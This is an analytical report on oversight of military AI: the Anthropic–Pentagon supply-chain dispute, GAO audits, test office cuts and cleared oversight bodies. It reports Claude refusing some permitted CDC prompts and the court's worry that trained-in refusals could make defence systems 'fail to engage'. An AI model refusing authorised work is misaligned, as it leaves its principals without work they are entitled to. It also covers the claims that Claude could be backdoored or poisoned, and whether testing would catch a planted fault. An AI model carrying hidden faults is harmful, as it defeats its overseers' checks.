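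Most of these details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage a military operation. His account is still probably accurate, since the government, which runs the systems and could have contradicted him, did not dispute it and relied on his description of the testing. However, the account covers only one developer, and OpenAI claims to have more control under its own contract.

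The evidence that helped Anthropic in court also shows that it had little ability to oversee military use of Claude. Its policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, although by January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from the Pentagon, a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist.

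### Reports from Venezuela and Iran

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

Court records describe a related incident but don't settle whether the report was right. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, raising the matter with a company that supplies software for operations. Michael named neither the executive nor the operation. The operation may well have been the one against Maduro, but the public record doesn't confirm this.

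It is also unclear what the executive asked the contractor. According to Lin's order, the record doesn't show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Both sides agree that Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it. Asking a contractor is what one would expect from a company that can't see for itself how the military uses Claude.

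The US military has confirmed that it used AI in the Iran war and says that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could mean many things. In an order of 8 April, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, a federal appeals court wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", but it didn't list the operations.

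Biddle cites another Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran for purposes that included "target identification". That phrase could mean anything from summarising reports about a building to proposing that the military bomb it. Biddle writes that this happened despite Hegseth's ban on Anthropic, but the ban gave the Pentagon up to six months to change suppliers, so using Claude in March would not have broken it.

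On the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit an Iranian school and killed 120 schoolchildren, by Biddle's count. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. His answer doesn't show whether Claude was involved, but it is consistent with what Anthropic told the court in the California case, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted before the dispute after 18 months of vetting. The clearance let the company support classified projects, but under the need-to-know rule it did not entitle the company to the records of a particular strike.

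This ignorance also makes it harder to improve the model. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a judgement based on how the company had trained and tested it. Records of Claude's performance in real operations would test that judgement better, but only the Pentagon could provide them. The Pentagon might have good reasons to refuse, since the images or text that misled the model would also reveal to an enemy what American intelligence had collected.

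### How Microsoft learned about an Israeli customer

Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows how a supplier can act once it learns more. On 6 August, the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Microsoft commissioned a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The more serious claim, that Israeli forces had used the recordings to choose targets for airstrikes, came from unnamed intelligence sources, and Microsoft did not confirm it.

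The company had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Less than three months later, journalists with sources inside the unit reported something the review had missed.

Even in the second review, Microsoft relied on business records such as accounts and internal messages, because its privacy commitments barred it from reading the customer's data. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information the company couldn't get.

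A developer whose model runs on a classified network is in a weaker position than Microsoft was. Microsoft ran the data centres, so its records showed roughly how much storage the customer was using, and it could switch the service off. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov through other companies and could not switch it off. Leaks about a classified use are also likely to be rarer, because fewer people know about it and those who disclose it risk prosecution. Microsoft also faced less commercial risk, because the Israeli defence ministry could not drive away Microsoft's American customers, whereas the Pentagon tried to do something close to that to Anthropic.

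### The argument that vendors should not set limits

According to Lin's order, the dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the restrictions.

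The Pentagon holds that the military answers to the president and the law, and that suppliers should not add limits of their own. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Amodei accepted part of this view in February, when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

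The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor never means to sabotage it. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. A possible example comes from Michael, who told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer with missiles on the way could fairly regard the phone call as useless.

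These are good reasons for the Pentagon to prefer a supplier without conditions, but they don't address who would notice if a use was unlawful or the model was unfit for it. They also don't show that a supplier with conditions is a danger to the country, which the Pentagon went on to claim.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

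### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which is why there are two lawsuits. One of them, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems. This section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress.

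The other law is section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under this Act, and the case goes directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
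| Early ruling | 26 March: Judge Lin suspends the designation | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come before the designation | Prompt notice and a chance to contest were enough |

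### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this, and the government did not challenge the company's evidence that it could not access a deployed model.

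The government then changed its argument. In later filings, it wrote that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude, and that real-time access was not its true concern. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first. The government had given no evidence that those tests would miss a planted fault, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any wrongdoing. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

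The officials' conduct also counted against them. Michael prepared his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that nobody in government really feared sabotage, and that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

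Congress was supposed to receive an explanation that would let it check Secretary Hegseth's reasoning, but he sent committees six identical letters that didn't discuss the less intrusive measures he had considered. Lin mentions that Congress didn't ask for more information. This dispute was unclassified and had been in the news for weeks, so committees may be even less likely to press for an explanation in a secret one.

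Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she wrote that it was free to choose its own AI supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her finding about backdoors is limited because she relied on evidence that the government had failed to dispute, and no independent expert had inspected the model for her.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

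Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges showed some sympathy for the Pentagon at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable. The third, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

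In the 25 September opinion, which Rao joined, Katsas found "ample support" for the view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. MeriTalk reports that he relied on restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude, which had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure how the model would behave. He wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

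Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the 2018 Act to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She did not consider an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product to be that kind of threat. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

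Whether Anthropic can enforce its restrictions depends largely on whether it has already delivered the model, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between Lin and Katsas. Lin found that Anthropic can't change a model that is already on a military network, but the company can train its next model to refuse certain tasks. That model would still refuse them on the classified network, without Anthropic needing access to it.

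Training is therefore Anthropic's only safeguard that still works fully after the move, and Katsas treated it as a reason to exclude the company. A developer that relied only on contract terms would worry the Pentagon less, but would be unlikely to find out if someone broke them.

The California record contains little evidence that Claude's training had caused trouble for the military. The government's main example was from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, the version Anthropic adapted for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals show that training can get in the way of legitimate work, but they are much weaker evidence of problems with Claude Gov.

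The Pentagon's tests should also catch many such refusals. If Anthropic had trained Claude not to help fire weapons autonomously, a realistic simulation of a missile attack would probably reveal it. Tests could miss a refusal that appeared only in rare conditions, which is the best argument for Katsas's caution. But any developer's model could fail unexpectedly in such conditions, including the ones the Pentagon has bought instead of Claude. Katsas's distinction rests on Anthropic's willingness to enforce its terms, and the Pentagon can remove that particular risk by buying from another developer.

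### Appeals and the move away from Claude

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

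For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider measures, including the order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon has gone ahead with the move to other suppliers regardless. On 5 March its chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended on 1 September. Vincent reports that about a tenth of the classified work still used Claude on 10 September, when Michael told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced since then that the move is complete. Even if Anthropic wins the remaining appeals, the Pentagon could still decide not to buy Claude.

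### What the lawsuits made public

The litigation revealed more about Anthropic's work for the Pentagon than either side had volunteered. The government filed its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, including Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei. Anthropic did not see the reasons for its designation until after it sued. The public account of Claude Gov's risk scores and of how the Pentagon tests new versions also came from the case.

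Few of the missing facts seem to be under seal. The Clearinghouse's list of D.C. Circuit filings, which runs to late August, has no entry marked as sealed. Neither side had any reason to bring most of the missing facts to court, because judges could decide whether the designation was lawful without knowing which operation the Anthropic executive had asked about, what soldiers typed into Claude, how high the risk scores were or whether the model contributed to any airstrike. A lawsuit over a contract can therefore make the contract public without revealing how the model was used in war.

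The Pentagon might also have kept much of this record secret, because Section 3252 allows it to limit what it discloses about a designation. If it does, the section bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority". Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argued that this bar has limits and that Anthropic had several ways around it. For instance, the wording may shield only the decision to withhold information, not the designation itself. The question did not arise in this form because the government filed everything publicly. A future defence secretary who expects to lose on an open record would have an incentive to limit disclosure, and a company would then have to win an argument about secrecy before it could dispute the facts.

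### The risks of objecting in public

Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagree about how much protection a developer has when it criticizes the Pentagon. Under Lin's reasoning, the Pentagon may drop a supplier for refusing its terms but may not punish it for explaining the refusal in public. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of the contract dispute, so the First Amendment did not protect the company. A developer can still publish essays about autonomous weapons, but if it also insists on a restriction in its contract, the Pentagon may be able to label it a security risk.

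That label is expensive. Anthropic estimated that, if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and possibly all of it, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. These are Anthropic's own figures, and its business grew after Lin suspended the measures in March. But a smaller developer might not survive the weeks before a judge intervened, and its managers would know this when deciding whether to object. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

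Asking questions also carried a risk. Michael's memo listed several developments that had raised Anthropic's risk level, including that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Lin rejected this, writing that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". But the appeals court also cited the dispute over an overseas operation as a reason for the Pentagon's uncertainty. A cautious company lawyer might now advise executives not to ask, even though asking was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn how the military used its model.

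Anthropic's public objection concerned contract terms, which it knew in full and could discuss. Objecting to a particular classified operation would be much harder. The company would first need to hear about the operation, most likely from an employee with a clearance, who could face prosecution for telling the public or even uncleared managers. The employee could raise the matter with Pentagon officials or with a cleared overseer, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. The company could refuse to supply the next model, but it might be unable to explain why to its customers, shareholders or staff.

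## What auditors with access have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, can investigate without waiting for an employee to come forward, because its staff have clearances and a legal right to most Pentagon records. The latest review of how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026, about two years after the audit began. In that time the Pentagon signed its first agreements with the four AI developers, put more companies' models on classified networks and adopted a new AI strategy, so parts of the review are out of date.

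### The Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, added six tenets in a memo of May 2021 to put the principles into practice:

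- **Governance:** each part of the Pentagon sets up oversight and makes clear who is accountable.
- **Warfighter trust:** users get training, and testers check systems with methods that include real-time monitoring.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** staff manage a system's risks throughout its development and use.
- **Requirements validation:** officials write responsible AI into the formal requirements, which state what a system must do.
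- **Responsible AI ecosystem:** the Pentagon works with allies, universities and companies on shared norms.
- **AI workforce:** the Pentagon recruits and trains people who understand AI.

A 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided this work into 64 "lines of effort", such as appointing a lead for responsible AI in each organisation.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from "a memo" and are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A project that departs from them has not necessarily broken a rule.

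The meaning of "Responsible AI" also changed during the audit. According to GAO's summary, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made the use of models without restrictive usage policies part of it. A supplier's ban on some uses, which might have looked like a safeguard in 2021, now counts against the model.

Part of the Pentagon's argument for responsible AI has always been that soldiers will be slow to adopt a system they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". His claim is persuasive for accuracy, since a targeting aid that often misidentifies vehicles is dangerous and useless. But a surveillance tool could work perfectly and still violate privacy and civil liberties, which Hicks's memo also promised to protect, according to MeriTalk.

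### What ten components reported

According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the auditors surveyed 10 components, the Pentagon's term for its armed services, agencies and commands, about 10 selected use cases, and each component answered for one. This fits both KJZZ's description of 10 officials who worked on 10 projects and Military Times' reference to 10 components. "Four out of ten" therefore means four projects, not that four components ignore the tenets in all their work.

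Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the review, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), lists the ten components: the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force, the cyber and special operations commands, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and two intelligence agencies, one of which specialises in imagery and maps. Central Command, which ran the bombing campaign against Iran, is not among them.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the auditors updated their summaries of the projects until March 2026. These were the main answers:

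| Subject | Answers about the 10 projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified risks, 4 had not |
| Requirements | 4 had none that matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The six projects with known risks may not be the worst of the ten. A team that looks for problems will usually find some, and teams are supposed to find them early under the tenets. The other four projects may have been harmless or at an early stage, or nobody may have looked hard enough.

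The finding about requirements is more worrying, although news outlets word it differently. KJZZ reports that the requirements for four projects weren't "aligned" with the tenets, which could suggest a conflict. EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched the tenets, which could simply mean that nobody had written them in. Even if the tenets were only left out, a contractor could meet every requirement without doing anything about monitoring or training, and the Pentagon would have little basis for complaint.

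Three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs. Some projects were in early stages, as Czyz pointed out, so the teams may still have had time to decide. But monitoring is easier to build into a system than to add later, and on a classified network the developer usually cannot monitor outputs for the Pentagon.

Two of the written answers concern secrecy. In one, Marine Corps officials said that tools for applying responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny. In the other, Air Force officials complained that companies did not disclose enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. In terms of Deeks's double black box, officials inside the first box, government secrecy, were reporting that they couldn't see into the second, the companies' models. Each answer came from one component,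 so neither shows how common the problem is.

### Why the answers can't be generalised

The Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The ten in the survey are less than 3% of the reported cases. EconoTimes reports that the auditors cautioned that the sample can't show how widely the findings apply.

Even if the auditors had drawn the sample at random, it would be too small to give a precise estimate for all 378 projects. If 4 of 10 random projects had no requirements that matched the tenets, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all projects would run from about 12% to 74%, or roughly 46 to 279 projects. To estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points, the auditors would have needed a random sample of nearly 80 projects.

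The sample was also not random, so random error is not the main problem. One project represented the whole Army, and another represented the much smaller Space Force. The components described their own work and had some reason to make it look good. Most of the answers came before the Pentagon had done much with the large language models it began buying in July 2025.

Ten cases can still disprove a general claim. If an official said that every Pentagon AI project followed the tenets, four answers from the Pentagon's own staff would refute it. The components had little reason to invent shortcomings, so their admissions are probably more reliable than their assurances.

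### An understaffed office and a council without a charter

The findings about headquarters don't depend on the sample. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has a Responsible AI Division that helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts there, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

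By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan to speed up adoption were incomplete. That is slow progress after four years, although the count doesn't distinguish nearly finished tasks from unstarted ones or weight tasks by importance.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where components discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. This explanation is believable, since the division had three people. Four components told the auditors they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. Joint Staff officials, for example, had trouble coordinating their tasks under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing. The questionnaire also went out during the gap, so the answers may be more negative than they would have been a year earlier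 or later.

The council is meeting again but has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet. GAO recommended that the CDAO write one and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, eight days after the review came out, and did not reply when NPR asked for a timeline.

The Department of Defense's 2022 plan had already told the council to formalise its role through a charter, so the auditors were in effect repeating the department's own instruction four years later.

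The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when a restructuring placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also negotiates with AI suppliers and promotes rapid adoption. The change could help the division influence projects early, but the division now answers to the official it would have to slow down.

### How auditors report on secret work

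Much of the October review concerns offices and plans that are not secret. When an audit involves restricted material, cleared staff read the records and write a full report for Congress and the agency. The agency identifies what it considers too sensitive to release, and the auditors then publish a version without it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) went through this process. The auditors reviewed the Pentagon's AI strategies and its inventory of AI projects, and issued a sensitive report in February 2022. The public version, released on 30 March, included a notice that it omitted information the Pentagon deemed sensitive. Because the notice disclosed the omission, the omitted material is what Pozen calls a shallow secret.

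The public version still disclosed that the Pentagon's inventory, meant to inform Congress as well as the Pentagon's own leaders, left out classified activities. It could report this without naming any classified project. Officials said they would fix the gap in a later phase of the work.

A weakness of the arrangement is that the organisation under audit decides what is sensitive. It could use that power to remove an embarrassing passage, and a reader of the public version could not tell. But members of Congress with access to the full version could compare the two, so removing a passage would be riskier for the Pentagon than refusing to answer a journalist.

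For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials involved. The auditors could look for suitable cases at the civilian agencies in public inventories and the news. The Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, but GAO's access let the auditors choose four cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities there.

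This sample can't be generalised either, but reading contracts is a better check than asking components to describe themselves. The auditors found that the Pentagon and the three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. This lapse does more harm when contracts are secret, because an official negotiating a classified contract can't learn from newspapers how the last one went wrong and may not be cleared to read about it.

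The auditors examined plans, staffing, contracts and procedures, but neither review measured how often a military model is wrong. A project's compliance with the six tenets on paper may therefore not reflect how well it performs.

The Pentagon usually accepts what the auditors recommend, but acting on it can take years. It agreed to all seven recommendations in the 2022 review and has since carried out six, by GAO's count. The remaining one is to define who is responsible for what when Pentagon organisations collaborate on AI. In 2024 officials expected to issue a charter for the CDAO by October, followed by a directive defining these responsibilities. The charter came out that November, but officials now estimate that they will finish carrying out the recommendation in April 2027, five years after agreeing to it.

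The October review asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to settle this and to act on earlier advice about its AI workforce. According to GAO, that advice included naming someone to define and identify the workforce, with a timeline. Without someone responsible for that work, the Pentagon can't easily tell whether it has enough people to judge the models it buys.

### The Pentagon's own independent checkers

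The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is better placed than GAO to find out whether a system works. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of major weapons. The director can see any Pentagon records the job requires, and a major programme generally can't move into full production until the director has told Congress whether the trials were adequate and the system was effective. The law also directly addresses the conflict of interest of a seller assessing its own model, by barring a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of their own product, except in roles they would have in combat.

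The director sends Congress an annual report and publishes an unclassified version. In early 2022 the office began producing a fuller restricted edition as well, which left the public with less detail on some programmes. The office has published more about methods for testing AI than about results. A December 2024 manual explains how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

These powers mostly cover large programmes and others that the director selects. A language model supplied to users of classified systems through a cloud service and a prototype agreement may never go through such a trial, even if thousands of analysts rely on it.

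The Pentagon's Inspector General investigates waste, fraud and mismanagement, and has staff with security clearances and a broad right to records. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that involves operational plans, intelligence or similarly sensitive matters, but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, along with the inspectors general of more than a dozen other agencies.

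The Inspector General's office often publishes its work with redactions, as it did with DODIG-2025-039, a report evaluating how the CDAO governs and buys AI. The report made two recommendations. The inspectors had already verified that the CDAO had carried out one, and the CDAO had agreed to address the other. Like the GAO reviews, the evaluation did not test any model.

### The cuts of 2025

In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff of 94 by about half, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He wrote that an internal review had found some of its functions redundant or not required by law, and that they slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

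Some duplication is plausible, because the armed services run their own trials and the director's staff mainly check the plans and results. But the services also want the systems they are testing, so it is useful for someone else to repeat their work. AI adds to the workload, since an update can change a model's behaviour and make an earlier trial out of date.

The test office's cut came during a wider reduction in the Pentagon's civilian staff. The Pentagon approved about 53,200 applications for a programme that paid civilian employees to resign, and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than usual between January and December 2025, according to MeriTalk. Hegseth had frozen hiring that February. He described the cuts as a way to "streamline the Federal workforce" and make government more efficient and responsive.

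The effect of these cuts on oversight is hard to judge, partly because the Pentagon has not measured it. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found in May 2026 that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects, although the law requires an appropriate analysis before such reductions. Officials had done some analysis and mentioned both better organisation and strained capacity. These findings cover the whole civilian workforce, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many AI trials the test office now skips or shortens, or of what the Inspector General's office has lost. The clearest case is still the Responsible AI Division, where seven of the ten posts were empty.

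### AI-drafted reports to Congress

The Pentagon has also begun to use AI to write some of the reports Congress uses to supervise it. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO data showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said at a Hudson Institute event that he could load the relevant papers into a model and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

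Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said he had asked a short-staffed team to generate a report with GenAI.mil. About a week later, he said, the team told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". He didn't identify the report.

This has good uses. Many required reports are routine, a late report doesn't help a committee, and a model can find a figure in a thousand pages faster than an official can. But neither man gave an error rate, and the team that praised the report had also produced it. Readers in Congress would be better judges if they knew which reports to examine.

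Officials spend some of those 200 hours typing and formatting, but they presumably spend others telephoning the people who run a programme and finding that their accounts disagree. A model that summarises the papers an official gives it will miss anything those papers leave out. An official who has only skimmed a fluent draft may also be unable to answer the committee's next question. The Pentagon could reduce these risks by telling committees when a model drafted a report and who checked it. It could also have a model redraft some old reports and count the mistakes.

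### The senators' letter

On 21 September 2026, three weeks before the GAO review came out, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote a letter expressing "growing concern" that national security agencies had put faster AI adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. All three are senior Democrats on committees that deal with defence or intelligence. Military Times appears to be the only outlet that has quoted the letter. Reed has also called for Congress to set "standards, and rules of the road" for military AI.

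The review supports the senators on staffing and coordination, where Pentagon officials supplied the figures. It doesn't connect any of these gaps to a failed operation or a mistaken strike. To look for such a connection, auditors would need to compare a system's recommendations with what happened afterwards, using records from the classified networks where the system ran.

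## Cleared committees, courts and inspectors as overseers

Several bodies outside the Pentagon already have a legal right to read classified records. They include committees of Congress and a secret court in the United States, and commissioners and review agencies in other countries. A legislature that wanted oversight of military AI could assign it to one of these bodies instead of creating a new one. But legislators designed most of them to supervise intelligence agencies, and some missed serious faults for years.

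### Members and powers

| Body | Who chooses the members | What it can see | Technical help | What it publishes | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Party leaders in Congress | Agencies must keep them informed, and they can issue subpoenas | Few specialists | Hearings and some reports | Only through laws and budgets |
| US armed services committees | The parties in each chamber | Pentagon briefings and reports, and they can issue subpoenas | Few specialists | Bills, hearings and reports | Only through laws and budgets |
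| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The chief justice | What the government files and what judges ask for | Outside advisers | Redacted versions of major opinions | Yes, it can refuse or limit surveillance |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with Senate approval | Executive branch records on counterterrorism | Some | Reports, after declassification | No |
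| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates, Parliament appoints | Intelligence agencies' records, unless ministers refuse | Few specialists | Reports, after redaction | No |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on the advice of senior judges | Records on the use of surveillance powers | Technology Advisory Panel | Annual reports | Yes, by refusing warrants |
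| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | The government, after consulting other parties | Any national security record except cabinet secrets | Its own technical staff | Redacted reviews | No |
| Dutch TIB (advance approval) | The government, from parliament's nominations | Ministers' permissions for special powers | A technical member | Annual reports | Yes, it can block a permission |
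| Dutch CTIVD (later review) | The government, from parliament's nominations | Both intelligence services' systems | Its own technical staff | Reports with secret appendices | Sometimes |

Members of Congress can see classified information because they hold elected office, so they don't need security clearances, although their staff do. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders, who usually cannot bring staff. A legislator who hears about an AI system this way would have to judge it without consulting an expert. In her Just Security article, Deeks lists thin staffing and limited expertise among the obstacles committees face even in their ordinary work.

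The intelligence and armed services committees cannot veto an operation, but they can put pressure on officials who ignore them. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's draft defence bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, who usually hear only the government's side. Since 2015 they have had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find it inappropriate. Some advisers are experts in communications technology. Deeks expects the court to demand an AI system's training data and error rates when the government relies on the system to justify surveillance. Patel isn't sure it would, and suggests Congress require the government to disclose this information. She adds that the court approves only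 the general rules for one large programme, under which the government targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 people abroad in 2024. She thinks the court could examine AI when it reviews those rules.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was probably the American body best suited to reviewing AI. It held a public forum on AI in national security in 2024 and, as Patel mentions, produced a report on facial recognition at airports. One of its five members, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist. In January 2025 the White House dismissed Felten and the other two Democratic appointees. That left one member, too few for the quorum the Board needs to issue reports in its own name. An overseer whose members the president can remove is a weak check on a programme the president wants, however good its access.

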